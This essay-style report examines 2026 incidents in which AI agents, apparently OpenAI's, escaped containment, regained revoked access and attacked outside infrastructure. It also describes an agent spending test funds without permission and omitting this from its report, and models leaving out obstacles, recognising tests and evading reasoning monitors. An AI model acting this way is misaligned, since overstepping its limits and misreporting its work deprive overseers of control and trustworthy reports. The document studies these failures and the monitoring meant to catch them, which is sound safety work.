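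In late September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

People could therefore still withdraw an AI's authority in 2026. The companies stopped valuable work at short notice, and no public account describes a model resisting the decision. The responses were large compared with the damage. Stix and colleagues would probably class even the July attack as a deviation, their mildest degree of loss of control. Yet it contributed to a two-week pause in training, a rewrite of OpenAI's security rules and a lawsuit.

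But these revocations were easy because they mostly affected work inside the companies, and few outsiders depended on what stopped. They correspond to the first year or two of the earlier example, in which revocation gets harder each year. They do not show whether a government could withdraw a model that hospitals and banks relied on.

The attempt in early July was less successful. OpenAI removed the agents' access and cleared their message board, but agents soon regained both. Fresh copies could find a similar way out, so no agent had to resist. OpenAI also didn't fully understand what it was trying to take away. Its stricter controls in August didn't prevent the September escape, though OpenAI responded much faster that time.

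Both companies have since made it easier to stop an agent. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's new system automatically blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff must now justify letting a test continue, whereas in June they would have had to justify stopping it. This change should make small warning signs harder to ignore.

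The companies still decide for themselves when it is safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this by late October, three weeks after training resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

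California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking damages and an order to stop what it calls unfair competition and a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. If so, the company knew far more about its agents than the people trying to restrain it.

### Systems that would not reveal themselves

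In most of these incidents, the agents did little to hide from people. The agents in July wrote openly about their plans, crashed a service that other people used and attacked a company that was monitoring its own servers. They also didn't use anything like salami tactics.

A record made up of incidents like these can be misleading. Suppose AI agents commit 100 unauthorised acts in a year and try to hide 20 of them from people. If people discover nine in ten of the open acts and one in ten of the hidden ones, they will know about 72 open acts and 2 hidden ones. Fewer than 3 percent of the acts they know about will involve concealment, although the true share is 20 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

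The public record contains some small signs of concealment. In October 2026, Ofonagoro described an OpenAI research agent that spent test funds without permission and left this out of its report (*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both of the company's November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

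This does not show that the model is hiding a plan, since an agent may leave out an obstacle simply because training has rewarded reports that sound successful. thezvi also accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but expects reading the reasoning to become much less useful where it matters most. If so, people would lose the kind of evidence that revealed the agents' goals in July.

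OpenAI's tests before it resumed training were only partly reassuring. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route may exist. It is also giving outside researchers access to its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo Research will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding unwanted behaviour. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

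Uuk and colleagues' October 2026 review of evidence on loss of control helps show how far one can generalise from the year's incidents. They based their verdict of "weakly plausible" on studies of models that predate those incidents. They found two studies supporting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, but no confirmation that it would arise under natural conditions.

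The Hugging Face attack was an unplanned case with a real victim, but it happened in a test with weakened safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

The incidents provide less evidence about the abilities a patient, deceptive AI would need. Such an AI would have to know when people were watching. Uuk and colleagues judged this awareness "weakly implausible" in the models they covered, though they warn that the result depends heavily on how one measures it. The behaviour of the November models suggests this judgement may already be out of date. Agents that gave up their own tasks to help others pass a test provide little evidence of self-preservation.

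Better experiments may not settle the question. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities responsibly under realistic conditions, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI would escape permanently would have to give it the chance to do so. They also recommend that governments collect incident reports, but warn that people might not detect the most severe incidents, or might be unable to recover from them.
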